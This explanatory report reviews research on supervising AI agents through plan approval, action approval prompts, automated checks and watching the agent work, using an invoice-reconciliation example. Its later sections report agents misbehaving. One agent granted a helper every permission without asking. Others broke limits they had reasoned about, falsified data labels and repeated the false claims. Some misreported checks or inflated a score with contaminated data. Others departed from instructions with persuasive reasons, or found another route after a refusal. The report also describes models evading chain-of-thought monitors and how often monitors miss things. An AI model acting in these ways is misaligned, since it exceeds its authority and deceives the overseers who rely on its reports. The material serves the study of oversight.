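The person and the agent can revise the plan over several rounds until the person accepts it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that works this way. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. If a request is unclear, the Orchestrator first asks a question. It then shows a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can edit any step directly, ask for changes in a message or request a new draft, and nothing runs until the user accepts the plan.

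The steps are in ordinary language, and the Orchestrator works from the same list the user sees. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing the plan as a computer program, which can express more complicated procedures but is harder for most people to read.

They hypothesised four benefits. Seeing the plan early can reveal that the agent has misunderstood an ambiguous request, before it spends an hour on the wrong job. People can add what they already know, such as that only the manufacturer's site sells the official laptop charger. In some fields, people may plan better than the agent. And a person who has agreed to the plan may not need to watch the run so closely. For Marta, the second benefit is probably the largest, because she knows that the steel supplier's delivery notes are in the warehouse system, not her email.

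To test the effect of human involvement, the researchers had a language model play the user. They ran Magentic-UI, with GPT-4o behind its agents, on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and calculation. Magentic-UI completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks on its own, 51.9 per cent with a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each task, and 42.6 per cent with a simulated user that had no plans but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini.

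These gains don't isolate the effect of co-planning, because the simulated user also helped when the agents got stuck and gave the final answer when Magentic-UI produced none. The better-informed user gave the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks, and revealed the correct answer in about 6 per cent of the tasks where Magentic-UI did answer. Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time. But a real person may also be tired or have no written solution, so the value could be lower.

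Twelve real users then tried the system for an hour each, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They often edited the plans beforehand, usually to add personal preferences, and found this easy. Several said the system followed the plan faithfully, but three were disappointed that it ignored their changes. Five found the plans wordy or complained that one step contained several ideas, which was also the flaw in the currency plan. Ten changed the plan during the run, with mixed success. One participant admitted being lenient with the plans because the system was new to them.

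This study had no comparison group, so it shows how people used the plan editor, not whether they got better results with it. Only 41.7 per cent wanted to use the system frequently.

Magentic-UI's developers also label each type of action as always irreversible (uploading a file), possibly irreversible (clicking a button) or never irreversible (scrolling a page). A separate model judges the "possibly" cases as they arise. Marta could use the same three labels in her plan and ask the agent to explain each step marked "possibly".

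### Different ways to change a plan

A user can correct a problem in the plan in several ways, and the choice affects the result. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible changes along three dimensions. Its prototype, AMBIPOM, shows the plan as a diagram in which each box is a subtask for one agent and each line carries a result from one box to the next.

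| Dimension | Option | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Semantic: describe the change in words | Marta types "check duplicates against delivery records" |
| Mode | Structural: alter the diagram directly | She draws a line from the delivery records to the duplicate check |
| Scope | Global: the whole plan | She asks the agent to treat all amounts as net of tax throughout |
| Scope | Targeted: a selected part | She selects the two matching steps and asks for a tighter tolerance there |
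| Level | Low: one small edit | She changes 2 per cent to 1 in a single box |
| Level | High: several edits combined | She splits "match and remove duplicates" into two steps |

Thirteen people from one industry research lab corrected plans for answering eight questions, such as how many chapters the books in a series have on average. Each person worked on four questions with a basic version, which allowed comments on the whole plan and small manual edits. They worked on the other four with the full version, which added targeted comments and high-level edits such as merging and splitting. GPT-4o wrote and revised the plans.

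The extra tools made the work feel easier but didn't improve the results. Participants reached the right answer in 37 of 52 tasks (71.2 per cent) with the basic version and 33 of 52 (63.5 per cent) with the full one. They took just over eight minutes per task with either version. With so few people, the small difference in accuracy may be due to chance, but there is no sign that a richer editor leads to better plans. The researchers conclude that the difficult part is verifying a change and fitting it into the rest of the plan.

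Most participants described broad changes in words and then fixed details by hand. One compared asking for a whole new plan to rolling dice. Ten inspected the plan carefully before running anything, while three ran it early and edited it based on what failed. Of the participants' 178 written comments, 169 were direct instructions such as "split this node", and the other nine described a problem and left the model to fix it.

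Participants also checked less as they tired. Early in a session, they recalculated figures and looked at intermediate results, but later they accepted output that looked plausible. Sessions lasted from 70 to 171 minutes. Reported trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, but the comparison is loose because the first figure is for language models generally and the second is for the automatic merge and split tools. The fatigue matters more to Marta, so she should check the payment steps and the assumptions first and the file formats last.

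A separate benchmark tested how well a model carries out the changes people ask for. The researchers made 1,150 faulty plans from 200 correct ones by introducing known errors, such as removing a step or merging two. They paired each faulty plan with an instruction that would correct the error. The model then either rewrote the whole plan, rewrote only a selected part, or produced a list of small edits for a program to apply.

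Rewriting only part of a plan kept the rest intact, as intended, but the repaired plan often failed to work. On the arithmetic questions, where the researchers could run the repaired plans, 84 per cent gave the right answer after a global rewrite and 55 per cent after a targeted one. The gap was widest when the repair meant merging parallel steps (76 per cent against 2) and almost as wide when it meant restoring a missing step (86 against 13). The lists of edits also averaged 55 per cent, and about a fifth of them contained an operation that the program couldn't apply, but they let a person read exactly what changed. For rewording a single step, all three methods worked about equally well, at 86 to 91 per cent.

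Targeted rewriting is weak partly because AMBIPOM deliberately hides the rest of the plan from the model. Accuracy rose to 66 per cent when the model could see the full plan but still change only the selected part. These results suggest that Marta should change a figure herself, and ask for a revision of the whole plan when she adds or moves a step. She should then use an ordinary comparison tool to see every line that changed, because revising the whole plan occasionally alters steps that nobody mentioned.

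The researchers also counted the faults that arose naturally when models planned the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and 16 that the software couldn't read, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced five. Many of the faults were wrong connections between steps in plans whose overall logic was sound. A supervisor today should therefore see far fewer bad plans than the people in the currency experiment did. But if only one plan in forty is faulty, the supervisor has less reason to expect a fault, which is the problem Bainbridge described with quiet displays.

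### Whether approving the plan is enough

People do seem to engage with the plans that agents show them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. But supervision is still needed after a plan is approved, because even a careful review leaves three kinds of problem.

The agent can carry out a good plan badly. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, 717 runs started from a plan with a perfect score, and 235 still ended in a wrong result. Almost half of these failures involved a wrong detail, such as an incorrect date or amount, and most of the others occurred because the agent couldn't produce a valid action. The trip to Japan probably accounts for most of these failures, because the agent tended to pick an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Improving the plan could not have prevented that. Even when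 participants checked each action, more than three-quarters of them ended up with the wrong trip.

The agent can also depart from the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which coding agents had to fix software faults, using four models and eight variations of the plan. Without an explicit plan, the agents relied on habits from their training, which were often incomplete. The standard plan improved results, and periodic reminders of it reduced violations. But a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. Approving a bad plan can therefore do harm, and an agent with a good plan may still need reminders.

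Marta could ask a second agent to compare the actions with the plan. The evaluation framework in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes instructions for this. They tell a model to find the original plan in the trace, note each deviation up to the next revision, and cite the steps involved. This detects departures from the plan but not a mistake in the plan itself, such as the misreading of "September's invoices".

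Some conditions can be discovered only during the work. Suppose the agent finds that one warehouse recorded no deliveries for the last three days of the month. Marta couldn't have spotted this in the plan, and the plan includes no good way to handle it. The agent might match those invoices only to orders, which would let it finish on time but would mean paying for goods that may never have arrived.

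If the agent then changes its plan to do that, Marta's approval no longer covers the work. The opposite problem arose in *Plan-Then-Execute*, where nobody could change the plan once execution had begun. A participant who noticed halfway through that the dollar sale was missing could not add it. Magentic-UI handles this better because its Orchestrator checks at each round whether it needs a new plan and, if so, returns to planning and asks the user to approve the revision. However, three of the twelve users found it excessive to request a change and then also have to approve it.

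The agent should ask Marta for approval again before making a change that affects something she decided in the review. Such changes include altering the goal or the meaning of "done", dropping a check, adding an irreversible step, spending more than the plan allowed, and sending data somewhere new. The agent should also ask if an assumption on her list turns out to be false. Matching without delivery records needs approval for two reasons, because it weakens a check and changes what counts as a match. Retrying a failed query or reading the suppliers in a different order doesn't need approval. When the agent asks, it should show the old and new lines of the plan side by side and state which work it has already done under the old ones.

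A trial run can settle some of this earlier. Three participants in the AMBIPOM study ran their plans early, and one in *Plan-Then-Execute* wanted to plan, test and then plan again. Marta could let the agent process 20 invoices, including a pair from the supplier that bills twice a week, with no access to the bank. She would see how it turns each line of the plan into actions before she approves the other 380.

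The remaining weakness is that the agent usually has to recognise a return point itself, and it failed to do so with the suspected duplicate. Where a return point depends on a number, such as more than 20 unmatched invoices or a total that doesn't add up, Marta can have an ordinary program stop the run. For the other return points, she depends on the agent's judgement or on somebody watching.

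## Approving, watching and interrupting the agent at work

Marta has approved the plan, and the agent starts on the invoices. She can now approve each action before it runs, watch the agent work and interrupt if necessary, or have an automated check approve routine actions and send her the rest.

| Way of supervising | What Marta must notice | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | That one request, among hundreds that look like it, would do harm or break a restriction she set | Damage, with her approval on record |
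| Watch and interrupt | Without any prompt, and in time, that the work is going wrong | Late: two hundred matches made by the wrong rule, or money already sent |
| Automated check with escalation | Which of the cases that reach her are real, and what kinds of mistake the check doesn't look for | Nothing on her screen, or a job that stalls because the check blocked a harmless step |

Claude Code lets users approve, watch and interrupt the agent's work. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode, in which the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and an auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Recent versions start in auto mode. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, still classed this kind of screening as academic,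 so there is little experience with it.

Many people supervise agents in more than one way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, which allowed more than one answer, 69 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works, 52 per cent said they check the result at the end, and 40 per cent said they let it run with little monitoring.

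### What an approval prompt leaves out

An approval prompt can be hard to judge even for someone who reads it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file damage by agents and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports only cover cases where damage occurred, so they can't show how often approval prevents it.

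*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of the prompt matters, with an example close to Marta's job. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the request doesn't show that the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows.

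Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
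| The same facts, joined into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Joining the facts into one statement may have helped further, but the adjusted estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People also refused slightly more harmless requests as the prompts became more detailed. When the problem depended on several linked steps, the log and the statement each led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

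The researchers assumed that the consequence statements they showed people were correct. A live system has to work out the consequences itself. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring software detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When the software misses a violation, the supervisor sees a prompt that makes the action look safe.

Marta could ask for the same kind of statement before she releases the payment file. The prompt "Send payments_sept.csv to the bank?" contains nothing she can check. She would have a reason to stop if it read "This file pays 388 of 400 invoices; 11 are exceptions; 1 is on neither list."

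### People and an automated check on the same commands

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of approval prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. The company suggests that many users are approving prompts by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't establish that, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive person would approve 99.9 per cent. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a request to run a routine command.

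Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of approval prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a standing permission for the agent to run commands, nearly always one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to see whether people notice dangerous commands. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case.

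The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed. That leaves 110 that neither caught. A firm requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, six more than with the check alone.

People caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the fall, but so could differences between the testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Testers who click quickly, for example, may be more likely to reach 50 prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when each tester would see the command.

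Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 per cent. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

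Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real work. However, users could choose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and would be misleading if the safety system flagged one mode more readily than the other. Anthropic gives no session counts.

The experiment has limits. Anthropic sells the agent and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The workspace was artificial, so a wrong approval did the testers no harm, and developers might be more careful with their own files. Each session had only one planted command, so the results are weak evidence of how any individual performs over a week.

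Above all, the experiment tested clearly dangerous commands, not poor judgement. Dropping Marta's invoice as a duplicate is an ordinary edit to a working file, so we can't tell from the 13.6 per cent or the 89 per cent whether a person or the check would have questioned it.

A catch rate also means little without the rate of false alarms, since a check that blocked everything would catch all 1,053 commands. The August article doesn't give that rate. It says that about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, but not how many of those blocks were right. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions from the company's staff.

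The same article reports that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The sample is small, but these cases resemble everyday overreach more closely than a planted command does. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. Anthropic concedes that the check is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

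### Independent replies and nearby experiments

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, responded on his blog the day after the August announcement. He agreed that people tire of confirming actions and that the check is better than constant prompts. But he noted that it still missed 11 per cent, and asked for more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could cause harm.

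Two independent experiments are relevant to the result, although neither is a replication. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with the plainest prompt refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

The other study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had 113 people without a professional software background supervise the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model to review them, and the third set standing rules in advance. Judging from the reported figures, personal approval blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach, automated review about 54 per cent and standing rules about 40 per cent. The difference between personal approval and automated review is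 small enough that it may be due to chance, but the study shows no sign of the huge advantage that the check had in Anthropic's experiment.

People may have done better in these two studies because sessions were short and bad requests were common (half of the requests in one study and seven of 18 in the other). Anthropic's testers met a single bad prompt among many routine ones, which is closer to watching Bainbridge's display, on which very little happens. The participants, tasks and dangers also differed, so the comparison can't prove this explanation. It suggests that a person can usefully review a handful of doubtful requests but will do badly with hundreds of routine ones.

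### Two hundred prompts a day

Suppose a supervisor answers 200 approval prompts a day, spending 15 seconds on each, and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. The approvals take 50 minutes a day. In a year of 250 working days, the supervisor answers 50,000 prompts, of which 50 are dangerous, or one a week.

| Who reviews, and at what rate | Share caught | Expected misses, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Person, early in a session | 17% | 41.5 |
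| Person, average in Anthropic's experiment | 13.6% | 43.2 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 47.5 |
| Automated check, same experiment | 89% | 5.5 |
| Automated check, at its rate on the 52 real cases | 83% | 8.5 |

If the supervisor answers all 200 prompts in one sitting, three-quarters of them come after the first 50, so the 5 per cent rate may be the most realistic for a person.

This sum's main omission is wrongly blocked actions. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, the check would block about 200 harmless actions a year, in addition to the 44 or 45 dangerous ones it caught at the 89 per cent rate. That is about one block per working day, and fewer than one in five would stop a dangerous action. Claude often finds another route after a block, so many of these blocks would lead only to a retry. But if every block went to Marta, most of her escalations would be false alarms, and she might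 learn to approve them without checking, too.

A stricter check raises more false alarms. In Anthropic's tests on its own staff's sessions, a stricter first pass, used alone, missed only 6.6 per cent of real overreaching actions but wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of routine ones. With 200 routine actions a day, that would mean 17 false alarms.

Better evidence about what an action does can reduce both kinds of error. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) pairs dangerous tasks with harmless ones that use the same request and command. Approvers that judged by the text blocked both alike. A system that ran each command first and judged its effects blocked only 1.0 per cent of the harmless tasks.

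The calculation also counts every danger equally, whether the agent loses a scratch file or pays the wrong supplier. It leaves out harmless requests that people refuse and mistakes that never produce a prompt. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented. Fifteen seconds is close to the median for the plainest prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Their consequence statement took 33 seconds, and at that rate 200 prompts a day would take about 110 minutes.

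### What people interrupt for

Someone who watches the agent can catch problems that approval prompts don't cover. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57 per cent said they watch the output and step in when needed. Their most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65 per cent), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) and changes beyond the request (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent named a risky or destructive command. So people who interrupt are mostly correcting the agent's judgement, which Anthropic's experiment did not test.

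If Marta watched the first 50 invoices, she might see "confirmed duplicate" beside a supplier that she knows sends invoices twice a week. She could stop the agent and correct the rule before it affected the other 350.

But she would have to be looking at that moment, and watching is tiring. In the same survey, 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely mentally demanding. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 42 per cent said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. Both studies rely on self-reports, so the true shares may be higher.

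### Experience and the rise in auto-approval

A February 2026 study by Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. The study covered millions of interactions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New Claude Code users let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. A turn is a stretch of work the agent does before handing back to the user.

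Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which gives this interpretation some support. If that share is the same at every level of experience, new users interrupted for this reason in about 1.6 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 2.9 per cent.

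But interruptions would probably rise even if people supervised no better than before. A user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing an approval prompt. Without these prompts, interrupting is the main way to correct it during the run. Also, 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, not because it had made a mistake. Even experienced users interrupted fewer than one turn in ten.

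The surveys offer some evidence that people approve requests out of habit. A third of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee described worrying about the prompts at first, then no longer caring once they all looked similar. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

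Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who grant agents more autonomy compensate by being more careful elsewhere. In 48 of 77 combinations of development activity and type of action, developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often, and they did not use safeguards more. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review.

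Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey found only an association, so it doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless.

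Part of the rise in auto-approval may come from users changing a setting to suit their preferences, since Claude Code then required manual approval by default. Anthropic makes this point in the study's text, as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

The evidence suggests that experienced users correct the agent's direction while it works, but that approving individual actions tends to become a habit. We can't tell from counts of interruptions whether these users supervise better. We would need to know how many harmful or mistaken steps occurred in each group and how many the users stopped.

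### Combining the modes in one job

Marta doesn't have to choose one mode for the whole run. She can watch the first invoices closely, because an error in a rule will affect every later invoice. After that, the automated check can handle routine queries and edits, while an ordinary program stops the run if the counts disagree. She then needs to approve only the few actions that she cannot undo, such as sending the payment file. If she sees three prompts a month instead of 200 a day, she can spend several minutes on each.

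Reserving some decisions for the supervisor only works if she delegates the rest. In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the run. People approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under these rules. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but did not reliably save time once the researchers counted the time spent setting them.

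Marta also needs to make clear what a refusal covers. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on in another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. Agents normally look for another route, which is often useful, but a bare "no" doesn't tell them whether the person objects to one action or to the whole approach. If Marta refuses a payment because the supplier's bank details have changed, the agent might reasonably try again with the old details. She should tell it not to pay that supplier until she has spoken to them.

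## What goes wrong when intermediate steps are hidden

Marta can correct, refuse or stop only what she can see, and the dropped invoice didn't appear in the payment file or the list of exceptions.

### Five sources of opacity

The simplest case is a step that the system never records. Suppose the amount on a blurred scan could be €4,180 or €4,780. The agent chooses the lower figure and enters it, and the log shows a successful read. Marta can't tell that the amount was in doubt.

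More logging would help with that, but it makes the record longer, and people can't find a step in a record they don't have time to read. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* includes 100 real sessions of developers working with coding agents. The part of the record the researchers used averages about 54,000 tokens per session. If a token is three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading that much takes about two hours and 40 minutes. The longest record would take over 16 hours.

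A summary can also misreport what the agent did. The same researchers rebuilt five documented problems from automated research as small test tasks and ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on them. In one, Codex had to check that a program could reach an outside service. It reported that the check had passed, but didn't mention that the check also passes when the program reuses a stored answer from an earlier request. Marta would have the same problem if her agent reported "bank details verified" after comparing them with its own copy from August.

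Sometimes the record is accurate but omits an assumption. In another of the five tasks, Codex compared two methods of training a model. It ran one method once, then tried 167 settings of the other and recommended the second because it scored higher. Its report gave the scores and the number of settings tried, but didn't say that it assumed the comparison was fair.

Finally, an agent can pass work to other agents out of the supervisor's view. Bansal and colleagues note that these agents may have different privileges and access to different information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which a user asked the model to set up a helper agent that would run every hour and repair failing code checks. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, source-control and task systems, and let it take individual actions without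 approval. A user who checked that the helper worked would have had no reason to look at its permissions.

Earlier agents often communicated poorly. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) had 99 people plan trips, write literature reviews or analyse data with an agent running on GPT-4o. They found communication failures in 65 per cent of the 150 sessions, such as the agent working without telling the person, not saying when it had finished or summarising an action inadequately. In 40 per cent, the agent lost track of the task or the conversation. The 65 per cent figure also includes ignored messages, so it doesn't measure only hidden steps, and the model is now long out of date.

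Even so, users preferred the joint results to what the agent produced alone in 66 to 86 per cent of cases across tasks. The researchers also compared two versions of the workspace with the same agent. In one, the person and the agent took turns. In the other, either could act at any time and the system notified both of changes. Professional travel planners and data analysts preferred the second version in 70 per cent of comparisons, although there were only 20 comparisons for each task. So part of the problem is the design of the workspace, and a better model alone won't necessarily solve it.

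### Whether the agent's stated reasons can be trusted

Many models write out a chain of thought while working towards an answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. If it doesn't, Marta can read every line and still misunderstand why the agent dropped an invoice.

In a common test of faithfulness, researchers put a hint in the question and check whether the model uses it without mentioning it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several such experiments, in which models frequently did this. It also cites evidence that models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, but two other studies it cites found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. If that holds for office work, Marta has more reason to trust the written steps in a long reconciliation than a one-line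 explanation of why two invoices are duplicates, because a model could identify the duplicates without any written reasoning.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested individual steps by deleting each one and checking whether the answer changed. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary on questions about sentiment and arithmetic. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained specifically to reason, needed 74 to 88 per cent of its steps on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent on medical questions. An unnecessary step isn't always false, since people also write down working they could have skipped. But a supervisor who checks each stated step may be checking text that had no effect on the answer.

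Reasoning can also look responsible while the model departs from its instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source texts they might object to. In 65.1 per cent of its reasoning on these texts, Claude Sonnet gave a reason not to do the task as instructed, for example that the source was misinformation, and then answered unfaithfully. GPT-4o most often failed by departing from the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3 per cent of cases. Someone who read Claude's reasoning without the original instruction would see a sensible concern about accuracy. In Marta's job, an agent told to copy amounts exactly might decide that an unusually high one is a typing error, change it and give a persuasive explanation.

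The evidence therefore doesn't support a single rate of unfaithfulness across models and tasks. A model can also give reasons that are true but incomplete. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors, and this varied sharply between model families.

The problem may be getting worse. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect Astra's misbehaviour from its chain of thought, compared with earlier models. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what its reasoning contains. It can also do far more without written reasoning, which weakens the reassurance from the earlier studies. If reasoning is most faithful when a model needs it, that protection now applies to fewer tasks.

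However, OpenAI explains in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside text that seems unrelated. Astra also behaved better overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, it received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. But OpenAI used a monitor to count the flags, so both totals omit whatever the monitor missed, and it may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

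Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers alarmed several safety experts. This design runs data through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more computation before the model writes anything. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and is still investigating what did.

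Even readable reasoning doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges and examined a set of runs in which it was especially likely to exceed its limits. According to the system card, Astra considered those limits in its reasoning in every run, but often broke them. Asking the agent afterwards is also unreliable. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 simulated runs and sometimes repeated the false claims when a person followed up. This is a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, but Apollo cautions that Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

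For many purposes, an agent's actions are better evidence than the reasons it gives. OpenAI finds that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing any reasoning, but that deliberate underperformance is hard to tell from an honest mistake. Marta rarely needs to make that distinction. To put the invoice back, she only needs to know that the agent removed it and that the warehouse recorded two deliveries. She can use the agent's explanation to decide where to look, then check that explanation against a record the agent didn't write.

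### From a hidden error to collapse

After the agent drops the September invoice, it uses the remaining invoices to calculate what the firm owes each supplier and build the payment file. It might also add a note that that invoice's supplier sends duplicates to the file of lessons it reads before each job.

Every later figure comes from that list, so the payments, the exceptions and the supplier's balance all agree. Only the original count of 400 doesn't match. In October the agent reads its note and drops three more invoices from the same supplier, this time without hesitation.

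In November the supplier stops delivering steel and asks for its money. Marta now has to find out why the invoices are missing. The agent may never have collected them, or it may have matched them to the wrong order or removed them. If the trace doesn't show which happened, she can't assume that only one supplier is affected. Rechecking two months of invoices at four minutes each would take her over 53 hours, whereas restoring the first invoice in September would have taken one minute.

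The workflow can now fail in either of the ways described earlier. If Marta rechecks all 800 invoices, checking and repair take more work than the agent saved. If she looks at 20, finds nothing and signs off the rest, her checking is nominal. And if she still doesn't know about the note, the agent will make the same mistake in November.

No study here has followed this whole sequence in a real office, so it is an argument about how the steps connect, but there is evidence for the early part. In a third Codex task from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, the agent improved a classifier's score from 71.67 to 75 per cent by adding 80 examples to its training data. Eight of them were altered copies of the records used to measure the score, so the improvement wasn't valid evidence that the classifier would do better on new data. Codex chose the new version and reported the gain. Anyone reading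 its report would have seen a sensible change followed by a better score.

A hidden change doesn't always spoil the result. In a fourth task, Codex switched to a backup method after a technical failure and unknowingly changed how the experiment used random numbers. In that run, the method being tested beat the old one by a wide margin. It still won when Codex repeated the task with a tool that helped it notice and correct the change, but nobody could have known that without finding the change and rerunning the experiment.

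### The arithmetic of ten steps

Small error rates add up over a long job. If a job has ten steps and each goes right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten go right is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9 per cent.

Suppose someone checks every step and fixes 80 per cent of the errors before the next step begins. The chance that a step leaves an error uncorrected falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the chance of a correct result rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. If they check only once, at the end, and fix half of the faulty jobs, the chance of a correct result is 59.9 per cent plus half of the remaining 40.1 per cent, or about 80 per cent.

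The final check also leaves more work to redo, because an early error affects everything after it. The table assumes that every repair succeeds.

| How the work is checked | Correct results | Checks per 100 jobs | Steps redone per 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 59.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Every step, catching 80% of errors | 90.4% | 1,000 | 40 |
| Once at the end, catching half; the supervisor can find the first faulty step | 79.9% | 100 | 119 |
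| The same, but she can't find it and redoes the whole job | 79.9% | 100 | 201 |
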